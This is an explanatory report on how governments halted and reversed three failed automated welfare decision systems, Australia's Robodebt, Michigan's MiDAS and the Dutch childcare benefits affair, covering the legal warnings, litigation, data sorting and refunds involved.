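# How governments reversed failed automated decision systems: Robodebt, MiDAS and the Dutch childcare benefits affair

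## What were these systems, and what does reversing one involve?

An automated decision system is software that makes or largely determines an official decision about a person, such as whether she owes a debt, has committed fraud or should be investigated. In the 2010s, Australia, the US state of Michigan and the Netherlands all gave such software a large role in their welfare systems. All three governments later accepted that many of the decisions were wrong or unlawful, and tried to reverse them. Australia's Robodebt scheme calculated debts for people who had received income support. Michigan's MiDAS (the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System) issued fraud determinations against unemployment claimants. In the Dutch childcare benefits affair, the tax office made tens of thousands of parents repay childcare allowance, some of them after a computer model had selected their files for checking.

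Delegation means giving a system a decision that officials used to make, whether by statute or only in practice. A halt is when the system stops making new decisions of the disputed kind. Reversal is the whole process after a failure. It starts with the halt and includes correcting past decisions, returning the decision-making to people, and repairing the harm. How hard reversal is depends a good deal on what went wrong, which differed across the three systems.

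### Robodebt: a year's pay spread over 26 fortnights

Australia sets most working-age benefits fortnight by fortnight, based on what the recipient earns in each one, so that help arrives when she needs it. The tax office holds the annual totals that employers report. For years the Department of Human Services, which ran the benefits agency Centrelink, had compared the two sets of records, a practice called data matching. The comparison produced about 300,000 possible discrepancies a year, and officers investigated the riskiest 20,000 or so. *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* (Glenn, 2017), a report by the acting Commonwealth Ombudsman, describes how an officer asked the recipient for payslips and, if none came, used legal powers to get payroll records from the employer. The officer could spread the annual figure over the period only when "every possible means" of finding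 the actual income had failed.

Robodebt turned income averaging from a last resort into the ordinary method. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes the process. The system divided a person's annual income from tax records evenly across the year's fortnights, then compared the average with what she had declared for each fortnight. If the average was higher, the department inferred that she had under-reported her income and invited her to rebut this. If she failed to, it demanded the money back.

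A simplified example shows the problem. Suppose a person earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, loses her job, spends the other 13 fortnights of the year on benefit with no earnings, and declares all of this correctly. Suppose also that the benefit falls by 60 cents for every dollar earned above A$150 a fortnight.

| | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights on benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Actual income per fortnight | A$2,000 | A$0 |
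| Averaged income per fortnight | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Correct cut to benefit | no benefit paid | A$0 |
| Cut implied by averaging | no benefit paid | A$510 |

Her annual income is A$26,000, or an average of A$1,000 a fortnight over 26 fortnights. The implied cut to her benefit is 0.60 × (1,000 − 150) = A$510 a fortnight, or 13 × A$510 = A$6,630 over the 13 fortnights in which she claimed it. She actually owes nothing, because she earned the A$13,000 attributed to those fortnights in fortnights when she claimed no benefit.

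For someone with the same pay every fortnight, averaging gives the right answer. When pay varies, it can err in the recipient's favour. On the same illustrative rule, a person on benefit all year who earns A$300 every second fortnight should lose A$90 each time, or A$1,170 in total. Averaging gives her earnings of A$150 a fortnight and therefore shows no overpayment. Glenn noted errors in both directions, and that the department had never modelled how many debts would be too high or too low. But people who claim income support for part of a year are disproportionately likely to have earnings that stop and start. The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, by an expert who reported to the later royal commission, points to students in particular, because the academic year straddles two tax years.

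One of Glenn's cases resembles the worked example. Ms H left a job in November 2010, moved, claimed unemployment benefit and told Centrelink that she had stopped working. The tax record showed her working for that employer for the whole financial year, so the system averaged her pay over the full year. This and a discrepancy involving a second employer produced a debt of A$5,874.53. She tried to get payslips, but the business had changed hands several times. The debt eventually fell to zero.

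Her trouble with the payslips shows the other half of Robodebt's design, in which a discrepancy became a debt unless the recipient disproved it. Under the old process, the department had to find out what someone had earned before it could call the difference a debt. It now stopped using its powers to ask employers. Recipients had 21 days to respond online to a letter that might have gone to an address they had left years before. If they didn't respond, the department averaged their income, and it often did the same if they confirmed the annual total. Mr S, a casual security guard, confirmed his total because it was correct, and received a debt of A$3,777.43 that a later reassessment also reduced to zero.

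The royal commission's overview chapter, in Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023), adds that staff deliberately left the compliance team's phone number off the letters to push people online. The department's website had advised people to keep payslips for six months, but the debts went back about five years. In the 2015 pilots only about 40 per cent of recipients made contact, so the department had reason to expect that it would use averaging in most cases. By late January 2017 its figures showed averaged debts for 76 per cent of the people who had gone through the online system, 99,404 of them.

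Software was only part of the cause. For a year before the online system opened, compliance officers worked through 100,000 discrepancies by hand under the same new approach, averaging income whenever a recipient did not answer or answered incompletely. Automation mainly added volume. Glenn records a plan for about 783,000 interventions in 2016–17, compared with 20,000 a year earlier on.

The scheme was approved quickly. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, the department proposed it to the social services minister on 12 February 2015 and a cabinet committee approved it on 25 March. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme dates the pilot to April 2015. A manual version followed in July, a small online release in July 2016 and the full rollout that September. In January 2017, after widespread public criticism, the department paused the system, then altered and resumed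 it. Glenn's April 2017 report judged the debts accurate on the information the department held, but the government's own legal advice of September 2019 contradicted that judgement. The government halted the scheme on 19 November 2019, announcing that it would no longer raise debts solely on averaged income. It announced refunds and settled a class action in 2020. The royal commission reported in July 2023, and in 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that two of the six people it had investigated had engaged in serious corrupt conduct.

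### MiDAS: fraud by default

Michigan built its system after the 2008 financial crisis. According to Carr, in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, the state's Unemployment Insurance Agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion by 2010, and the state auditor had found that the agency might have missed millions in overpayments and had collected no fraud penalties for more than three years. The agency wanted software that would find fraud and collect on it. The resulting system's distinctive feature was auto-adjudication, which meant that it issued fraud findings without an official deciding the case.

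The process started with a discrepancy, usually between what a claimant had reported and what an employer had. Innocent mismatches could easily occur. Northern Express, a Michigan newspaper, described a claimant with a part-time job that paid every two weeks. She split each payment in half and reported the halves as weekly income, while her employer reported the actual pay for each week. MiDAS flagged her because the figures differed, and it took her a year and a half to clear herself. One critic told Michigan Public (2015) that when the two accounts disagreed, the system treated this as possible fraud by the claimant, never by the employer. According to an early opinion in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute Inc* (US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan), claimants who sued also alleged that MiDAS averaged a quarter's income over its weeks, the same calculation Robodebt made over a longer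 period.

Claimants then received a questionnaire. *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC*, a later opinion in the same litigation from the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, describes the steps. Claimants had ten days to answer if they had chosen electronic correspondence and fourteen if they used paper. If they did not answer, the agency's "logic trees" (fixed chains of if-then rules) produced a finding that they had knowingly misrepresented or concealed information. Certain multiple-choice answers led to the same finding, even when the claimant also indicated that she did not mean to give false information. MiDAS had no programming that could establish intent, which is the only difference between fraud and error.

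The software's finding carried a penalty of up to four times the overpayment. At the top rate, according to the Michigan League for Public Policy, $1,000 in overpaid benefits became a $5,000 debt. For Patti Jo Cahoo, the first named plaintiff, an alleged overpayment of $7,095 brought a penalty of $28,380. A claimant had 30 days to appeal. After that, MiDAS sent a demand for payment and, if she did not pay, intercepted her state and federal tax refunds. If the refunds did not cover the debt, the agency took money from her wages. Between May 2014 and July 2016, the state collected $5,983.71 in this way from another plaintiff, Kristen Mendyk, after sending the notices to her old address. Mendyk later conceded that she had reported a wrong amount but maintained that it was a mistake, which MiDAS could not distinguish from fraud.

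People also took part in MiDAS fraud decisions, despite the term "auto-adjudication." A human examiner opened the fraud case against Cahoo, and staff could issue findings themselves using the same logic trees. Two of the companies that had worked on MiDAS argued that, because of this human involvement, the plaintiffs could not blame the system. The court disagreed, since the agency's rules required a finding of fraud against anyone who failed to answer, whether staff or the software applied them. One of the companies, the consultancy CSG, had advised that an examiner review each decision the software recommended, but that an examiner who disagreed should need a manager's approval. This would have made it harder to reject the software's recommendation than to accept it.

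MiDAS opened for claimants in October 2013, according to a 2023 appeals court opinion on FindLaw, and the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency turned off auto-adjudication in August 2015. The agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017) then announced an agreement in a federal lawsuit that made the new practice binding. The parties to a separate class action for damages settled in October 2022, and a state court approved the $20 million payment in January 2024, more than eight years after auto-adjudication ended. By then the agency had hired the consultancy Deloitte to build a replacement, which it planned to have working by 2025.

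### The Dutch affair: a model, officials and a harsh rule

The failure in the Dutch case was only partly automated, and accounts that blame a faulty algorithm leave out most of what happened. The failure had three causes, which did different kinds of damage and required different remedies.

The Dutch tax office paid childcare allowance as a monthly advance and settled the exact amount after the year ended. From 2013 it used a self-learning model for risk scoring, which ranks applications by their predicted likelihood of error or fraud. Officials manually checked the applications with the highest scores. One of the model's many indicators was whether the applicant held Dutch nationality, and the national data protection authority concluded in 2020 that this use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory. The model influenced who came under suspicion but did not decide whether anyone had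 to repay.

In the Dutch childcare benefits affair, officials decided how to treat families, and many families came to their attention without any risk score. A dedicated anti-fraud team went after childcare agencies it suspected of organising fraud, and treated the parents who used them as suspects too. Officials stopped payments before finishing their inquiries and asked for documents without explaining what was missing. They also labelled parents as having acted with intent or gross negligence, which shut them out of ordinary repayment plans.

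Parents had to pay part of the childcare bill themselves. If a parent could not prove that she had paid her whole share, the tax office held that she had no right to any allowance for that year and reclaimed all of it. The country's highest administrative court accepted this reading for years. Suppose a family had childcare costs of €12,000, an allowance of €10,000 and a share of €2,000 to pay. If they could document only €1,500 of that share, they would have to repay the full €10,000 over a €500 shortfall. This demand followed from the rule, so an official working by hand would have reached the same figure, and switching off the model would not have changed it.

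The allowance dates from 2005, and both the risk model and the anti-fraud team from 2013. The administrative court abandoned the all-or-nothing reading in October 2019. In 2020 the tax office stopped using the model, and the government set up the UHT (Uitvoeringsorganisatie Herstel Toeslagen) to review cases and compensate victims. A parliamentary committee published its findings in December 2020 as *Ongekend onrecht* ("unprecedented injustice"), and the cabinet resigned in January 2021. The UHT mainly uses integral assessments, which are full reviews of individual parents' files, to decide who counts as a victim and what basic compensation they get. It was still carrying out these assessments in 2025.

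### What a reversal has to restore

A government can stop a system in a day, but a full reversal may have to restore or repair five things: the power to decide, past decisions, the software and data flows, the workforce, and the people harmed. These do not all happen at once, and a government can succeed at one while failing at another.

A minister or legislature can return the power to decide to officials by order, which makes it look like the simplest power to restore, but the order achieves little if officials keep applying the software's rules. Michigan passed a law forbidding fraud findings based solely on discrepancies identified by a computer. Staff took part in decisions again after August 2015, but the plaintiffs in Cahoo's case alleged that staff used no more discretion than MiDAS had.

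Halting a system affects only future cases. Every decision it has already made stays in force, along with any payment plan or wage deduction attached to it, until someone reverses it. A government can re-review the decisions, which means deciding each case again by hand or by rule, or it can issue a blanket refund, which repays everyone in a defined group without examining individual cases. Re-review is slow and depends on old records, while a blanket refund is quick but also repays people who did owe money. The number of decisions matters with either method. Carr puts Michigan's false accusations at about 40,000, and the Australian refunds went to about 381,000 people.

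Reversing an automated system is also difficult because the faulty function is seldom the whole program. MiDAS also handled the ordinary administration of unemployment insurance, so Michigan could not just shut it down. Seven years after the halt, the State of Michigan's *Settlement of civil rights class action alleging false accusations of unemployment fraud* (2022) still described changes to the "decade-old" system as upcoming. Australia's data matching was older than Robodebt and had worked well for manual reviews, so reversing Robodebt did not require ending the exchange of data, but someone had to work out which parts of the process were sound.

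Automation also removes the staff who would otherwise do the work, usually by design. Robodebt's projected savings depended on involving departmental staff as little as possible. The old team had handled about 20,000 files a year, roughly a fortieth of the number planned for the online system. A department that returns to human decision-making must therefore hire and train many people or investigate far fewer cases, and it may need experienced staff to re-review past cases at the same time.

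A refund repays the money the state took from people but does not compensate them for what they lost as a result. Cahoo alleged that she lost her home. Carr describes foreclosures, repossessed cars and claimants who were still failing credit checks years later.

In physics, hysteresis describes processes that are harder to reverse than to carry out. For example, iron becomes magnetised in a magnetic field and keeps some of that magnetism when the field is removed. Removing the remaining magnetism takes a field in the opposite direction. Applied to government, hysteresis means that returning to an earlier state takes more time, money or effort than leaving it did. Return may still be possible, and one can estimate the degree of hysteresis by comparing the time, money and effort needed in each direction.

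A slow exit can reflect a government's unwillingness to stop a system or the difficulty of undoing what it did, and comparing the cases requires separating the two. Robodebt was under heavy public attack by the end of 2016 but did not halt until November 2019. Almost none of that delay was technical, because the department had shown it could pause the system when it did so in January 2017. The delay reflects the government's unwillingness to stop, since the difficulty of undoing what the system had done became apparent only in the years after the halt.

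## Who stopped the three systems, and how long did that take?

About five years before Robodebt halted, government lawyers doubted that it was lawful. Michigan stopped auto-adjudication within about four months of the first federal lawsuit over it. The Dutch repayment rule and risk model ended at different times, both more than two years after a tax office lawyer warned that the office had wronged parents.

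| | First documented warning | Immediate cause of the halt | Halt | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Advice from government lawyers, late 2014 | Solicitor-General's opinion, sought because of a test case | 19 November 2019 | about 5 years |
| MiDAS auto-adjudication | Federal lawsuit, April 2015 | The agency's own decision, with the lawsuit pending | 7 August 2015 | about 4 months |
| Dutch all-or-nothing repayment rule | Tax office lawyer's memo, March 2017 | New ruling by the highest administrative court | 23 October 2019 | 2 years 7 months |
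| Dutch risk model | The same memo | The tax office's own decision, during a privacy inquiry | mid-2020 | over 3 years |

These intervals are only roughly comparable. The Australian advice concerned the basis of the scheme, while the Dutch memo concerned how officials had treated one group of families, not the rule or the model itself. In Michigan, someone may have objected before the first lawsuit, since claimants were already appealing fraud findings.

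### Australia: warnings that stayed inside government

Two departments shared responsibility for Robodebt. Human Services ran the payments and wanted the scheme, while Social Services administered the legislation. In late 2014 Social Services lawyers advised that a debt calculated by averaging "may not be derived consistently with the legislative framework", according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the report*, which summarises the royal commission's findings. Human Services' own analysis that year showed that just over 95 per cent of averaged debts differed from the amount staff calculated by hand.

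A Social Services official again advised strongly against the proposal in January 2015. Human Services responded by removing the words "averaging" and "smoothing" from its brief to ministers. The version that went to cabinet in March included a promise not to change how the department assessed income.

The warnings were internal, so people outside government had to find the fault themselves. On 8 March 2017 the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviews government decisions, held that averaging was unlawful because an annual total was not enough evidence of a debt. The department did not appeal. An appeal could have brought the question to the Federal Court, and the department could not have limited that court's ruling to one person. A tribunal decision settles only the case before it, and the tribunal did not routinely publish first-level social security decisions, so few other recipients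 could have learned of this one. In the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), Justice Beach noted that the government kept the scheme going despite "numerous" tribunal decisions rejecting averaging.

The Ombudsman had two chances to warn the public about Robodebt. During the Ombudsman's 2017 investigation, Social Services officials first withheld the 2014 legal advice, then supplied it with a new opinion that reached the opposite conclusion. They also told the Ombudsman's office that Human Services had adjusted the scheme to meet Social Services' concerns, which the royal commission found was false. At Human Services, an acting secretary had asked for legal advice on income averaging in January 2017. The commission found that the permanent secretary stopped the work because she feared it might expose the scheme's unlawfulness to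 the Ombudsman. The Ombudsman's report appeared in April with a letter from the head of Social Services vouching for the scheme's legality, and both departments kept citing the report in their defence.

In early 2019 Michael Manthorpe, the next Ombudsman, drafted a section on legality for a follow-up report. On 8 March the new secretary of Human Services told him that the legal position was "not uncertain", and within a week he agreed to remove the section. On 27 March the government's solicitors advised her that a recipient challenging her debt in court had good prospects. The secretary did not correct what she had told Manthorpe, and he published the report in April without the section. Manthorpe (2019), in *Submission by the Commonwealth Ombudsman*, told a Senate inquiry that the department had made significant progress on the 2017 recommendations and now had to revise fewer debts. He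 dated the submission 23 September, the day before the department received the opinion that ended income averaging.

### Why conceding cases kept Robodebt alive

The recipient in the solicitors' advice was Madeleine Masterton, who had a debt of A$3,725.04 from a period when she was studying and working part-time. Her lawyers, Victoria Legal Aid, describe the case in *An in-depth look at our robo-debt test case* (2020). They applied to the Federal Court in February 2019 for a ruling that the debt was unlawful. Within a week Centrelink cut the debt to A$602.87. It then recalculated again, this time without averaging, accepted the income she had originally declared, and found that she owed nothing. The government argued that without a debt there was no longer a dispute for the court to decide.

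That argument had some force, because Australian federal courts decide actual disputes and do not give general opinions on the law. It also let the department keep averaging out of court indefinitely. Whenever someone sued, staff could check that person's real earnings, as they had routinely done before Robodebt, and withdraw the debt. People who had not sued would still owe debts calculated by averaging. Conceding Masterton's case cost the government less than A$4,000, while losing it would have put at risk all of the about A$751 million it recovered in unlawful debts over the life of the scheme.

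The department knew it was likely to lose Masterton's case. InDaily's *Department ignored legal advice on robodebt* (2022) reports that the government's solicitors rated her chances as "very good", and that internal emails showed that officials chose to recalculate her debt instead of letting the test case proceed. At a later hearing, the royal commissioner described the official attitude as "hunker down and wait to be sued", according to InDaily's *Robodebt victims had ‘ice cube’s chance in hell’ with Centrelink* (2023). Officials were right to correct wrong debts, but they did so for people who sued while issuing the same kind of debt to others.

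Victoria Legal Aid responded by bringing a second case in June 2019, for Deanna Amato. She had worked full-time for most of the tax year, then switched to casual work when she began studying. Averaging overstated her income almost fourfold in the six fortnights in dispute. She learned of the A$3,215.38 debt only when the government took her tax refund of more than A$1,700, because Centrelink had been writing to an address she had left almost three years earlier.

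Once she sued, Centrelink used its legal powers to get her payslips and found that it had overpaid her by A$1.48. Its own calculations, later obtained by her lawyers, showed that it had also underpaid her by just over A$480. Centrelink wiped the debt, but the New Daily's *Centrelink clears robo-debt in legal case* (2019) reported in September that a hearing would probably still go ahead. Wiping the debt did not settle the whole case, because the government had held her refund unlawfully. It eventually paid her A$92 in interest on the refund. The court listed the case for December.

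Meanwhile, the Masterton case had led to the legal advice that ended the scheme. In March the government's solicitors had recommended asking senior counsel, possibly the Solicitor-General, about averaging as a whole. Human Services took five months to prepare and send the request. The Solicitor-General's opinion arrived on 24 September, but the responsible minister, Stuart Robert, did not learn of it until 29 October. Social Services, which administered the legislation, received it on 7 November. On 8 November Robert ordered Human Services to stop, and it announced the halt on 19 November.

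The Federal Court made orders in Amato's case eight days later, with both sides' consent, declaring that her averaged income could not support a debt. No judge had to decide the question after a contested hearing. The litigation stopped Robodebt by forcing the government to ask a question that its officials had avoided, and by October outside counsel had told them that they had no properly arguable defence against Amato.

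### Michigan: a short fight over the halt

MiDAS issued automatic fraud findings for 22 months, though its managers had reason to worry much sooner. Metro Times, a Detroit newspaper, reported that fraud cases spiked immediately after the launch in late 2013, with nearly 27,000 the following year. In April 2015, individual claimants, the United Auto Workers union and the Sugar Law Center, a legal advocacy organisation, sued in federal court (*Zynda v. Arwood*, U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, 2016). The agency stopped adjudicating cases automatically on 7 August 2015, a date taken from the period covered by a later court order (Watson and Corrigan, *Judge orders Michigan to stop collections relating to alleged unemployment insurance fraud*, World Socialist Web Site, 2017).

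No judge ordered the halt. The court did not rule on the state's attempt to have the case dismissed until March 2016, when it threw out only one of several claims. Other events that might seem to explain the halt also came after it. The docket in the Michigan Supreme Court (2021) record shows that claimants filed the state class action on 9 September 2015. On 1 October 2015, the US Department of Labor told states that they could not rely on a computer match alone to find fraud. Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) dates the state auditor's findings to February and April 2016. What the auditors and federal officials published cannot have caused the halt, though they may have been pressing the agency privately before then.

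Carr attributes the 2015 changes to years of public criticism, but the system was then less than two years old. The timing better fits the lawsuit and press coverage. Metro Times published a long investigation, "Criminalizing the Unemployed", on 1 July 2015, five weeks before auto-adjudication ended.

Michigan's agency would also have found it harder than Australia's to end the lawsuit against it. Forgiving one claimant's debt would not obviously have satisfied a union suing over the treatment of many. Michigan's agency also had less to lose by halting its system. Its staff, who used the same logic trees, could still find fraud, whereas Robodebt's savings depended on averaging. The Australian government had expected the 2015 package that included Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

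Michigan's unemployment agency voluntarily stopped making automatic fraud accusations in August 2015. In principle, it could have resumed them until a settlement in February 2017 made the halt binding. A few weeks before the settlement, and 17 months after the halt, a federal judge ordered the agency to stop collecting from people accused under the old system.

### The Netherlands: the rule ended before the model

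In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the Dutch tax office, wrote in an internal memo that the office had acted wrongly towards parents who used a childcare agency in Eindhoven and should compensate them. Her memo became public only in October 2020. The National Ombudsman, Reinier van Zutphen, investigated the same case and published his report in August 2017. He criticised the office for stopping the allowances of 232 families before establishing any wrongdoing, and recommended an apology and compensation. He had no power to order either, and two years later the families were still waiting for compensation.

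From 2018, reporters at the newspaper *Trouw* and the broadcaster RTL Nieuws investigated the affair, while the members of parliament Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten kept demanding documents from the government. This pressure mattered because the Council of State, which includes the highest administrative court for benefit cases, had for years upheld the tax office's all-or-nothing reading of the law.

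On 23 October 2019 the court abandoned that reading and held that the tax office could set the allowance in proportion to the costs a parent had paid. The family in the earlier example, who could document €11,500 of their €12,000 in childcare costs, would now keep about €9,583 of their €10,000 allowance and repay about €417. The legislation had not changed. In a 2021 review of their own work, the court's judges acknowledged that they had kept to the strict reading for too long.

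Three weeks after the ruling, a government-appointed committee published its first report. Its chair was Piet Hein Donner, a former minister who had led the Council of State until 2018. The committee described the tax office's treatment of the Eindhoven parents as "institutional bias" and recommended compensating about 300 of them. Menno Snel, the junior finance minister responsible, resigned that December.

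The tax office stopped using nationality to assess risk in October 2018 but kept scoring applications on other indicators. It switched off the whole risk model in mid-2020, around the time the data protection authority published its findings on nationality. That was roughly nine months after the court changed the repayment rule and almost three years after van Zutphen's report.

The parliamentary committee reported on 17 December 2020, and the cabinet resigned on 15 January 2021. By then, the all-or-nothing rule and the model were no longer in use. The report and resignation mattered for political responsibility and for what the government then promised to victims.

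### How ministers and agencies defended themselves

Australian officials said that averaging was a long-standing practice and a last resort, and that decision-makers could rely on the best evidence available. Centrelink had averaged incomes before Robodebt, but seldom, and usually with the recipient's agreement. The royal commission accepted that averaging could be lawful where other evidence showed steady earnings. But even the best available evidence has to be good enough to support the decision, and an annual income total alone was not.

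Ministers said they had relied on their departments. Scott Morrison, who took the proposal to cabinet in 2015 as social services minister and later became prime minister, said the departmental advice was wrong, according to the news agency AAP. In his 2026 *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct*, he also pointed out that the anti-corruption commission had cleared him of misleading cabinet. The royal commission had been more critical, finding that he should have asked why officials first told him the scheme needed new legislation and then, within weeks, that it did not. His successors could cite worse briefings. The human services department told Michael Keenan, who became its minister in December 2017, that the legal basis was "sound" and that the Ombudsman had endorsed the scheme's accuracy.

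Robert said he had "worked hard to get the legal advice and close down" the scheme, as quoted in RealKM's *Robodebt royal commission findings revealed, individuals referred for criminal prosecution*. He ordered the halt ten days after learning of the Solicitor-General's opinion, which supports his account. But the royal commission found that he had known of the solicitors' draft advice since 4 July, and that he went on publicly defending the accuracy of the debts with figures he knew could not be right. He said cabinet solidarity required him to defend government programmes. The commission accepted that it required him to support the policy, but not to make false statements about it.

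By the time it settled, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency was calling automatic fraud findings a "former practice" and saying that the agreement put in writing reforms it had already made. Dutch officials told the parliamentary committee that the law had left them no choice, and ministers said that the warnings had not reached them. The court's earlier rulings give the officials' claim some support on repayments, but the claim does not explain why they stopped allowances before finishing their inquiries.

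### Was switching off the easy part?

No court halted the software itself in any of these three cases, although a Dutch court ended SyRI, a separate risk-scoring system, in February 2020. Ombudsmen in two countries investigated early but could not compel anyone to act. Press coverage led to a pause and some modifications to Robodebt in 2017, and in the Netherlands it kept the affair in public view until the court acted. Litigation was the most effective route in Australia and probably in Michigan, mainly because of what officials expected to happen if a judge ruled.

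New disputed decisions stopped quickly once someone with authority had decided to stop them. The Robodebt announcement came 11 days after the minister's order and nearly eight months after the solicitors' draft advice. Human Services had already suspended averaging from February to August 2017 for people who had received a first letter but had not completed their review.

Stopping the collection of existing debts took much longer. In November 2019, Services Australia, formerly Human Services, said it would freeze repayments on debts based only on averaging. The Canberra Times later reported that the agency had continued raising debts for more than six months, though the passages it quoted from the Ombudsman's report concern collection. The agency explained that its debt system could not easily freeze particular debts and that staff had to identify the averaged ones largely by hand. The Ombudsman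 replied that the agency should have frozen every debt from the programme at once and restarted collection only on those that proved sound.

Manthorpe (2020), in *Supplementary submission by the Commonwealth Ombudsman*, described people who kept paying Robodebts after the agency began freezing them. Some had set up direct debits, which the agency said it could not cancel for them. Others had "agreed" to their tax office figures, perhaps without realising that Centrelink would average them, and the agency did not at first freeze their debts. One person with a frozen Robodebt was also repaying an unrelated debt through deductions from their benefit. When the unrelated debt was paid off, the deductions automatically went towards the frozen one.

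## How were wrong decisions found and undone in Australia and Michigan?

Services Australia had to identify the debts based on averaged income before it could refund them, but its system stored the amount of each debt without recording whether averaged income had been used to calculate it. Michigan's agency knew which fraud findings MiDAS had issued on its own. It chose to decide every case again, so it had to examine what each claimant had earned and intended years earlier.

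### Sorting the debts by hand

The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Services Australia's Income Compliance Program* (2021) is the fullest account of the Australian search, which began straight after the halt in November 2019. Staff examined each debt and put it in a category. Category A debts rested wholly on averaging, category B debts rested partly on it, and category C debts rested on other evidence, such as payslips. Category D was for averaged debts where staff saw "clear evidence" that the recipient had agreed the figures matched their earnings, and category Z was for debts from outside the programme.

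Identical earnings in consecutive fortnights suggested that a debt was based on averaging, because few casual workers earn exactly the same sum for months on end. When the system spread A$26,000 over a year, for example, the file showed A$1,000 in every fortnight. Staff therefore started with debts where at least 90 per cent of the period showed identical consecutive earnings, then moved to those with some identical earnings, and finally to those with none. In February 2020 the agency added debts from the year before the online system opened and others that its first search had missed. These additions produced more than 97,000 further averaged debts, nearly a fifth of the total it later reported.

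Identical earnings did not by themselves prove that income had been averaged, since a person on a steady wage has them too. Officers also compared the earnings on file with the dates in the tax record and read any notes their colleagues had left. The Ombudsman thought the guidance relied heavily on officers' skill and judgement. The agency answered that the officers had all done compliance reviews before and knew what averaged income looked like. It checked every decision by a novice, 2 per cent of those by proficient staff and various other samples, about 45,000 decisions in all. It did not require officers to record why they had classified a debt a certain way, so a person who disputed the result had no recorded reasons to respond to.

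By the end of February 2020 staff had assessed 96 per cent of the debts, and by May they had more or less finished. In June the agency estimated that it might have missed between 2,000 and 6,000 averaged debts, and by October it had found 113 of them. KPMG, a consultancy the agency hired to check the process, called the method reasonable given the state of the records, but noted that the agency had accepted a high risk of missing some debts. Even 6,000 would be about 1 per cent of the total. People whose debts had been missed were unlikely to find out, because the agency had told everyone to wait until it contacted them. The Ombudsman recommended writing to everyone who was not getting a refund, and the agency agreed.

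### Why recovery went on during the search

Services Australia kept collecting each debt until an officer had classified it as based on averaged income. The agency said it could not freeze all Robodebts without also freezing unrelated debts owed by the same people, because its software distributed each person's repayments among all their debts in a fixed order. It added that restarting collection of valid debts later might confuse people.

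The second reason is weak. Australian governments already pause debts after floods and fires, and the Ombudsman thought people could cope with another pause if the agency explained it. The technical reason shows only that the agency could not easily freeze Robodebts alone. A national pause on debts began on 3 April 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic, so a broad freeze was evidently possible, although it meant collecting some valid debts a few months late.

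A frozen debt could still harm people, because the law barred anyone with a recoverable debt from getting a lump-sum advance on their benefit. One person had a job offer but no money for petrol to get there. Staff refused each request for an advance because of a debt that was later found to be based on averaging. The agency suggested other options to people in this position, including repaying the debt in full. After the Ombudsman objected, the agency moved their refunds to the front of the queue.

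### The refund decision of May 2020

On 29 May 2020 the government announced that it would refund everything people had repaid on debts based wholly or partly on averaging. It estimated that there were about 470,000 such debts. By August the count was 525,648, roughly 70 per cent of all debts raised under the programme. In law, the head of the department set aside each of these debts and substituted a decision that nothing was payable, which "zeroed" the balance. People who had paid got their money back, including any interest and recovery fees, and people who still owed money on these debts no longer had to pay it.

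Staff only had to establish how the agency had calculated each debt, not what the person had earned. They could usually do this from the agency's own files, whereas recalculating the debt would have required payslips up to ten years old. As a result, the government refunded too much in some cases. If payslips supported A$2,000 of a debt and averaging supplied the other A$500, the recipient got back all A$2,500.

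The way the group was defined produced some odd results. Suppose the agency had overpaid two people by A$1,000 each. One ignored the letters, so the agency averaged her income. The other received a debt based on averaged income, sent in her payslips, and had the debt corrected to A$1,000. The first would have received a full refund, but the second would have received nothing because her final debt no longer relied on averaging.

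About 1,400 people had challenged averaged debts at the Administrative Appeals Tribunal before the halt without fully succeeding. The agency at first told its staff that these people could not get refunds because it had no power to change a tribunal decision. The Ombudsman objected that they should not be worse off than people who had never appealed. The agency agreed to look for a solution but warned that any solution would depend on its legal authority.

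The decision also excluded debts from before July 2015. The agency had found in a small sample of its earlier compliance work that averaging contributed to debts in 17 per cent of cases from 2009 and 24 per cent from 2011. It agreed to cancel the averaged part of an older debt if the person asked for a review, but people who did not know how the agency had calculated their debts had little reason to ask.

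### Tracing and paying people

The agency could easily pay current recipients because it had their bank details. It wrote to most of them between 13 and 24 July 2020 and transferred the money within a few weeks. Former recipients were harder to reach, and old addresses had helped cause many of the debts. The agency asked them to confirm their bank details through myGov, the government's online portal, and paid those who did within five business days. It sent reminders and text messages, made phone calls, bought advertising and had an outside company check addresses. It set no deadline for claiming. The payment system could send no more than A$6,999 to one person in a day, so larger refunds arrived in instalments.

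By 3 September 2020, less than ten months after the halt, the agency had refunded A$620.4 million and cleared the debts of 356,570 people. It said this was 86 per cent of the work. The refunds eventually totalled about A$751 million for about 381,000 people, excluding any money they received through the class action.

Services Australia accepted seven of the Ombudsman's nine recommendations and "noted" the other two, which concerned whether refunds were final. After setting aside a debt based on averaged income, the agency could still raise a new one for the same period if it obtained payslips or bank statements. The Ombudsman wanted the agency to say publicly whether it might do this and, if so, to explain the basis for any new debt and the right of review to the people affected. The agency committed to none of this, so people who received refunds in 2020 had no assurance that they could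 keep the money.

People who asked for a review of a debt outside the refund group could also be left without a decision. Staff were instructed to put an informal review on hold if they could not verify the person's income. People could not go to the tribunal without a formal internal decision, so a hold could block an appeal indefinitely. One person asked for a review three times over seven months, and the agency did not start any of them. The agency agreed to finish reviews where it could not verify income, using whatever evidence it had other than averaged income.

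### The reviews that nobody finished

The refunds covered debts that the agency had already raised. When the scheme halted, the agency also had about 240,000 open reviews, in which it had found a discrepancy but had not yet decided whether the person owed anything. By September 2020 it had reduced these to 199,065. Some of these people had received letters warning that the agency would average their income if they did not respond, and the Ombudsman worried that this threat was still influencing what they told the agency.

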